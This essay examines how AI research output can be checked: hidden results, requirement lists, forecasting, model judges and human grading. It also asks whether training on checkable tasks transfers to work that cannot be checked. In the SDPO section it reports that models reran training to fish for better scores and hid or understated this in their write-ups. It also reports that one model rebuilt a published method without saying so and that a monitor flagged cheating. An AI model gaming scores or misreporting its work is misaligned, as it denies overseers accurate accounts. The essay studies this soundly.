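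These results cover only failures people already know how to measure. A failure that nobody has noticed has no benchmark, so agents have no score to improve. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) uses "streetlighting" to describe forecasts that rely on whatever is easiest to measure. The paper divides AI research into more than 60 tasks so that people can see which parts of the job a benchmark covers.

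A measurable sub-problem can also differ from the original problem in an important way. One open question in alignment is how people could supervise AI more capable than they are. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an experiment where nine agents worked on a smaller version of this problem, in which a strong model must learn from a weaker one. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 if it does as well as a model that learned from the right answers. The agents reached 0.97 for about $18,000. But calculating that score requires the right answers, and people supervising a more capable AI might not have them.

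*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, in which agents improved a metric that stood in for an alignment question. The metrics often failed to capture the intent of the question. Each project also produced a couple of hundred code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read them often got the wrong impression. These problems make it more plausible that automated research could look convincing but contain critical errors that nobody notices, which is the main worry in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*.

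### Listing requirements

The experiment in which 12 models tried to reproduce one piece of research used a list of requirements. The research, by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei in 2018, was about debate as a way to supervise AI. In the debate, two players argue over a picture of a handwritten digit, one defending the true digit and the other a false one. They take turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small neural network, which picks the winner after six pixels. To reproduce this, a model must write code that trains the judge on sparse pixels and lets the players plan their moves by searching ahead.

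The researcher wrote down 14 requirements for a correct program and gave each model three attempts. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, years before GPT-5. Pass-or-fail grading made the ability seem to appear all at once, because almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, after which most succeeded. Some of the late failures were very close to correct, including one in which a missing minus sign turned the two opponents into partners.

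The list could have been useful for measuring progress before it was useful for training. Its partial scores separated even the early models from one another, but training compares several attempts by the same model. If all eight attempts meet the same three requirements, their advantages are all zero, even if the next model would meet five. The partial scores therefore may not contradict the researcher's view that a check would have had nothing to grade in the early models' attempts.

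The 14 requirements could be written because the experiment had already been done and published. For new research, experts can list what a sound study needs, such as a fair comparison, but not the steps that lead to a discovery nobody has made. The 2018 paper may also have been in the models' training data, and one task is weak evidence for a general claim.

Requirements also differ in importance. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on 11 tasks from the work of their organisation, Epoch AI, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. They scored the results against the standards Epoch AI applies to its staff. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, yet Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

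For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A study with that mistake could meet most of its other requirements and still be wrong. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that work.

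### Hiding a known result

One way to check open-ended research is to compare its outcome with a known result that the researcher hasn't seen. Unlike a list of requirements, this doesn't restrict how the researcher works. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test based on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 to have seen it in training. Each model had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one, with 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The test compared the size of each model's improvement with SDPO's, so the models could use any idea they liked.

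Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method also slowed training considerably. The figure falls to 15% after accounting for the slowdown and excluding improvements from outside the task's scope, and Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models reported better results than this, after repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described the repeats in its transcript as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up didn't mention them at all. Chen and colleagues' monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and most of the 39 used the same trick. The hidden result gave Epoch AI a clear number to compare with the models' scores, but its researchers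 still had to check how the models had produced those scores.

Hidden results can also end up in the training data of later models. Before Epoch AI had finished its write-up, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still didn't match the original score. Making the method work was therefore also difficult, even for models that knew about it.

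Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used hidden results to evaluate work that can't be scored with a single number. They call their method a shadow evaluation. They found two teams who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made them public. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. Each team then reviewed the agent's paper on its question as it would a conference submission.

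The two agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents proposed promising directions, some close to those the authors had taken, but tested them on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and presented these as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with over half of their model budget unspent.

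The agents also had a fairly good check. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to send drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems the human authors raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their experiments. A failed software test often shows roughly where the problem is, while a criticism like "this dataset is too small to support your conclusion" may mean starting the study again. A more accurate reviewer would probably have made little difference to these agents.

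The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), two members of the team, add in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for their position in the debate about superintelligence, so they recruited colleagues who didn't all share it. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are still a very small sample, and stronger models have since replaced the ones used.

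### Waiting for the outcome

Forecasting is the clearest case of work that nobody can check today but anyone can check later. A single forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong, so checkers need a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. One common rule, the Brier score, gives a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if an event with forecast probability *p* happens, and *p*² if it doesn't. If the true probability is *q*, the expected penalty is

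*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the penalty is lowest when *p* = *q*. A forecaster can't expect to gain by exaggerating or by hedging. Luck has a large effect on the score for any one question but matters less over hundreds.

AI has improved quickly at forecasting. The platform Metaculus runs contests in which AI systems and people answer the same questions. Professional forecasters beat the best AI systems in the early rounds, but AI entrants have climbed the rankings since 2025.

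Delay alone evidently doesn't prevent progress when there are plenty of questions and most are resolved within months. These results don't show how the models improved, though. Some of the gain could come from better general reasoning or search tools rather than training on past forecasts.

For research, outcomes arrive later and are harder to interpret. *TastyBench* uses citations as a delayed check on research taste, the ability to tell which approaches will succeed. It ranks papers by how fast they gain citations, estimated by fitting a straight line to each paper's citation count over time. Models then have to predict which papers will rank higher. This needs no expert graders, but citations also depend on the topic's popularity and the authors' fame. Using older papers avoids the wait, but a model may have learned from its training data which ones became famous, just as GPT-6 Astra had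 learned about SDPO.

Waiting helps most when the work contains predictions. A strategy memo that forecasts what competitors will do is much easier to judge after six months. But two experts who disagree about whether a plan for controlling future AI systems is sound may well still disagree two years later, because nothing in the meantime will have tested the plan.

### Can models judge research directly?

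If a model could judge research as well as an expert, developers could use it as a checker and would rely less on the other methods. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this ability on proposals for AI safety research written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four experienced researchers separately scored each set of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. To estimate how far experts agree, Baig and colleagues compared one pair's preferences with the other pair's scores.

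| Preferences compared | Estimated agreement |
|---|---|
| Experts, before discussion | 53% |
| Experts, after discussion, where they felt strongly confident | 68% |
| Experts, on the final 92 pairs, whose scores also differ by at least two points | 77% |
| Best model, Claude Fable 5, on the same 92 pairs | 60% |

The 77% therefore measures agreement on fairly clear cases, and the experts agreed much less on the full set. Fable 5's 60% is only just distinguishable from chance, because a model that guessed on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95 out of 100 tests. It scored 69% on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When two proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

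Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse, scoring near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. This is some evidence that the ability to judge research doesn't automatically improve with other abilities. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion, so both might do better with more time and a chance to look things up.

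A judge that agrees with experts 60% of the time, and is equally likely to err in either direction, has a Youden's index of 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. Training could in theory still make slow progress with this judge if its errors were random. But a model in training could learn to exploit a systematic error, such as favouring proposals that closely echo the question. Models' assessments of novelty are also unstable. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes to the evaluation setup can produce very different verdicts.

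### Grading samples of real work

Human grading remains the fallback, but paying for it is a problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, which increases the need for human grading. Benchmarks tend to leave out tasks that are hard to grade, so they may overstate how well AI would do at a whole job.

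One proposal is to collect tasks from work that engineers and researchers are doing anyway:

1. Before starting, the engineer saves a copy of the project and writes a few lines about what the work should achieve.
2. The engineer does the work and saves the result.
3. An AI model expands the few lines into full instructions and drafts criteria for a model judge, and a person checks them.
4. An agent attempts the task from the saved copy.
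5. The model judge grades the attempt, or the engineer decides whether it could have replaced their own work.

The engineer has just done the job and already knows where the difficulties are. The proposal estimates that a grade would take less than 5% of the time it took to create the task. It suggests spending about as much on grading over a task's lifetime as on having a person do it once. For a 40-hour task, a grade at 5% would take two hours, and the budget would cover 20 of them. Clear failures take less time to grade, so most of the effort would go on borderline attempts.

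Twenty grades are enough to compare several models, or to find out whether a model judge agrees with the engineer. They are far too few to use directly in reinforcement learning, where the group of attempts at one task can contain 64. The engineer may also favour an attempt that resembles their own solution, as Kirgis and colleagues might have done in their study. Some work, such as exploratory research, would still be hard to grade, even for the person who had just done it.

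### Which obstacles would more money or time remove?

Much of the difficulty in these studies is cost. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because a careful review takes an expert days, but both reviewers were confident in their verdicts. With more money, the team could have hired more experts and studied more papers. Epoch AI could likewise repeat its test with new unpublished methods, while checking forecasts mainly requires waiting for the outcomes.

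Experts can disagree even when they share a standard. The researchers in *TASTE* sometimes disagreed because one had misread a proposal, which a short conversation could correct. They also disagreed about whether a technique would work. Running the experiment could settle that question, so the obstacle is again cost or delay.

Peer review is harder to classify. Kirgis and colleagues recount that NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Some of the disagreement comes from reviewers who are rushed or poorly matched to the papers, which more money could improve. Some may come from different ideas about what makes a paper worth publishing, which hiring more reviewers wouldn't resolve.

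A test from political science separates the two kinds of disagreement better. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. PhD candidates and AI graders compared the proposals with summaries of published papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist, without knowing which were which. For each pair, they answered two questions: which study's design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which would teach us more about something important.

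On design, GPT-4 beat Snyder's papers only 9% of the time, but almost all the leading models released since January 2026 beat them more than half the time. Human and AI graders agreed on this improvement. Political scientists share a good deal of knowledge about what makes a design convincing. For example, comparing states that adopted a policy with states that didn't is weak evidence, because the states may differ in other ways. The newer models had learned to look for natural experiments, in which something close to chance decides who is affected.

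Graders mostly judged Snyder's questions more important. But the human graders didn't consistently agree with one another, so Hall and Myers doubt that the quality of a question in this field is clear enough to give AI a target. A larger panel wouldn't supply that target. A university department could still train a model to match one professor's taste, much as Anthropic's engineer did with web design. The model's score would measure how well it predicted that professor's opinion, and other political scientists could reasonably ask why that opinion should decide which questions matter.

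## Does training on checkable tasks improve work that cannot be checked?

A department would need many of a professor's verdicts to teach a model that professor's taste, and a new set of verdicts to teach it another kind of judgement. Training on checkable tasks might avoid this work. A model that has debugged thousands of programs may have learned to notice when a result looks wrong and find out why, a skill that is also useful in a study of road safety. If such skills carry over, many hard-to-verify tasks don't need their own checker.

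The argument for transfer has three premises:

- Checkable and uncheckable tasks need some of the same skills, such as planning and correcting errors.
- The training tasks are varied enough for the model to learn those skills, and not just tricks that suit one kind of task.
- The training doesn't badly damage other abilities that the uncheckable work needs.

### Do the tasks share skills?

*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) cites research suggesting that learning mathematics improves people's general reasoning, and examines whether it does the same for language models. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model that had only been pre-trained. They trained one copy on mathematics alone, using GRPO with a reward for correct answers, and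 trained another to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions.

| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning on maths | Imitation on maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| Medical exam questions (HeadQA) | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
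| Questions about a text (CoQA) | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |

Reinforcement learning clearly helped with programming and science, but it helped only a little with medical questions and hardly at all with following instructions. It also made the model use words such as "But" and "So" more often when solving maths problems, which fits the idea that the model had learned general habits of reasoning.

All these tests have answer keys or fixed rules, so the experiment shows transfer only between checkable tasks, and that transfer is uneven. Huan and colleagues measure it by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain on maths. For four tests that need little reasoning, including the last two in the table, the result is 29%, but without CoQA it would be about 5%. CoQA asks questions about a supplied text, and a model that scores 10% on it before training may not be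 answering in the expected form. The training may therefore have improved the form of the answers more than the model's understanding.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) also tested open-ended conversation. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, which were maths problems, questions with known answers from many subjects (mostly scientific), or ordinary chatbot requests. The reward came either from a checker with access to the right answer or from a reward model trained on people's preferences. The trained models then answered two sets of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and a model judge compared their replies with those from older versions of GPT-4.

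| Training | Maths problems solved (MATH500) | AlpacaEval 2 wins | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths, with a checker | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Many subjects, with a checker | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Maths, with a reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Many subjects, with a reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Chat, with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

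Maths training more than doubled the win rate on Arena-Hard, but some of the gain probably has a simpler cause than transfer. A model straight from pre-training often fails to end its replies. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the untrained model's replies ran to the length limit, compared with 3.2% after maths training. These replies can't explain the whole gain. Even if all of them lost, the untrained model won only about 36% of its other comparisons, which is still below its win rate after training. It may have had other faults of form, such as repeating itself.

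Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to hold a conversation. Maths training raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8% to 23.3%, and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0% to 27.2%. Two runs of the same training on Qwen differed by up to two points on most tests, so these gains could be mostly chance. Chat training with the reward model raised the scores to 35.1% and 45.9%, so the model still had plenty of room to improve. Maths training improved Llama's maths by only 3.2 points, compared with 8.2 for Qwen, so there was less improvement to carry over to chat.

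Transfer in the other direction, from chat to maths, was stronger. Training on chat prompts, only 4.4% of which were about mathematics, improved Qwen's maths almost as much as training on maths problems did. Both kinds of training may teach a shared skill, or they may mainly make the model more consistent at what it can already do. On competition problems, maths training raised the success rate from 7.7% to 14.3% with one attempt at each problem. With 32 attempts, the share of problems solved at least once was 33.3% before training and 38.9% after, a much smaller relative gain.

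*Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) reports training three Qwen3 models on word association, a task closer to creative work. The changes across ten measures of creativity were small and mixed. The score for inventing unusual uses for objects didn't change in the smallest model, rose slightly in the middle one and fell slightly in the largest. All three got better at explaining cartoon captions, but by less than 0.1 points, from starting scores between 2.1 and 2.8.

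#### Who judged the open-ended replies?

Yin and colleagues didn't have people rate the replies, but they had a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also judge three of the trained Qwen models. The chat-trained model still beat the maths-trained one, but its lead on Arena-Hard fell from 15.2 points to 7.7. Gemini didn't judge the untrained model, so the evidence that maths training improved Qwen's conversation comes from a single model judge.

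### Does more variety help?

Barnett and colleagues accept that skills from today's reinforcement learning generalise poorly and deteriorate quickly outside the settings where models learned them. They blame the small number of training environments, so they want models to practise in thousands of varied ones.

Yin and colleagues' results give this view little support so far. When they replaced the maths problems with questions from many subjects but kept a checker, the AlpacaEval score rose by 5.2 points and the Arena-Hard score by 1.7. Another team's model, General-Reasoner-4B, trained on 46 times as many of these questions and did about as well as the model trained on 5,000 maths problems. Replacing the checker with a reward model made more difference. It added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval with the questions from many subjects, but only 4.4 with maths problems, probably because two replies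 to a maths problem differ in fewer ways that a reader would care about. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives a clear explanation and a confusing one the same reward.

Varied training had a limited effect on computer use too. The *Echoverse* model practised on ten kinds of imitation application but improved much less on real websites than on the imitations.

However, none of these experiments approaches the scale that Barnett and colleagues propose. Yin and colleagues' prompts each needed only one reply, while many of the proposed tasks would be whole software projects in which a model must find and fix its own mistakes. Even so, Barnett and colleagues think that training on such projects could produce a sophisticated programmer that isn't competent at high-level management or at planning outside software.

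### What can the training damage?

The damage depends heavily on the training method. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, training a model to imitate solutions to maths problems cut its instruction-following score from 69.2% to 42.3%, while reinforcement learning on the same problems left the score almost unchanged. They also compared more than 20 publicly available reasoning models from other developers. Most of those that did well at maths hadn't improved in other areas, and the training method predicted transfer better than model size did.

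Reinforcement learning can also do some damage. When Yin and colleagues gave their chat-trained model further training on maths, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, though its Arena-Hard score didn't. Further training on questions from many subjects caused almost no loss. Developers can therefore limit the damage by choosing what to train on and in what order.

They can also miss damage to qualities they don't test. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) notes that RLVR research has focused on average task performance and paid little attention to what happens when users give a model a different persona. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it judges. A model's preferences as a judge and the quality of its own writing can therefore change separately, so an experiment on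 transfer should measure both.

### Does taste transfer?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks models have poor taste and judgement in many fields, especially those where reinforcement learning is difficult. By taste and judgement he means making good decisions when the right choice isn't obvious. He thinks these abilities are improving much more slowly than models' general ability to work as agents, and that they don't currently generalise well between fields. He suggests that a model's taste and judgement in a field come mostly from pre-training or from reinforcement learning in that field. He guesses that pre-training progresses two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole, which would explain why taste lags in fields with little direct training.

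His evidence is largely his own experience of using agents to automate small AI safety projects. Poor judgement became the biggest obstacle, as the agents made bad choices or mistook weak work for good work. He could often compensate by having them do a project much more thoroughly, and they completed fairly straightforward work that might take a person a day to a few weeks. He also suspects that bad incentives in training cause some of the apparent stupidity, in which case better checkers might reduce it.

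Some evidence on AI research fits his view. In *TASTE*, two strong agents scored near chance at judging research proposals. Hall and Myers's study of political science partly goes against it, because newer models were much better at designing convincing studies, which also takes judgement. But nobody outside the AI companies knows whether those models were trained directly on research design, so the improvement may not have come from training on checkable tasks.

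### Long projects with no checks along the way

A long project can be hard to train on even if its final result is easy to check. Suppose a programming project takes months and depends on twenty design decisions, each of which a model gets right 80% of the time. If one wrong decision ruins the project, only 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, of attempts succeed. If the model trains on groups of 64 attempts, about 48% of the groups will contain no success, and the model will learn nothing from them. If a test followed each decision, the model could learn from every one.

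The agents that rebuilt existing programs could test their work one command at a time. Many valuable projects can't be checked this way. Nobody can tell in the second week whether a new product's design will suit its customers, and the goal may change. It is also often unclear what the finished work of a long project should do. If this objection is right, AI's advantage in programming may shrink as projects get longer, unless skills from short, checkable tasks transfer to long ones.

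### How do OpenAI's agents do on different research tasks?

In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that coding agents working on the company's own research completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated rate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to mid-October, the estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

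The two kinds of work probably differ in difficulty, so we can't tell from the rates how much checkability matters. If it decided everything, one might expect the opposite order, because engineers can run code and time it, while deciding whether a strange-looking training run has a problem can take judgement. But Greenblatt notes that engineers need costly experiments to confirm that many changes to a full-scale training run are correct and efficient, and code that serves millions of users may be similarly costly to check. Monitoring may also consist largely of recognising familiar faults.

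The increases since March are also hard to interpret, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers whom OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgement. They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights about pre-training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. These remarks suggest that agents' judgement is behind people's but improving. They don't show whether the improvement came from pre-training, direct practice on research or transfer from other tasks.

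### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Improvements in released models can't settle the question. A model that gives better legal advice than its predecessor may have practised on thousands of legal questions with rubrics. Researchers would need to start with a model that can already hold a conversation and whose full training data they can inspect. To test transfer to advice for tenants in disputes with landlords, for example, they could train three copies with the same amount of computing:

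| Copy | Practises on | Earns a reward for |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Programming, maths and office tasks, with nothing about law or giving advice | Passing checks written in code |
| Direct | Tenants' questions | Advice that housing lawyers rate highly |
| Format only | The same tasks as the transfer copy | A complete reply in the right format, even if wrong |

The transfer copy's rewards must come only from code, because a model judge could train the copy to produce the kinds of answers the judge scores highly. The format-only copy shows how much of the improvement comes from learning to finish an answer properly. That learning may explain some of Qwen's gains.

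Housing lawyers who hadn't rated the training replies would then compare each copy's advice with the original model's, without knowing which had written which. Let T, D and F be the win rates of the transfer, direct and format-only copies. The share of the direct improvement that transfer achieves is

(T − F) / (D − F)

If the win rates are 56%, 70% and 51%, the share is 5/19, or about 26%. The lawyers would need to make about 800 comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from 50% at the usual 5% significance level.

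Repeating the experiment with 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of checkable task, but the same total number of attempts, would test whether variety helps. If Barnett and colleagues are right, the share should rise with the number of kinds. If Greenblatt is right, the share might rise for questions that mostly require a careful reading of the lease, but it should stay low for questions of judgement, such as whether the tenant should accept a settlement.
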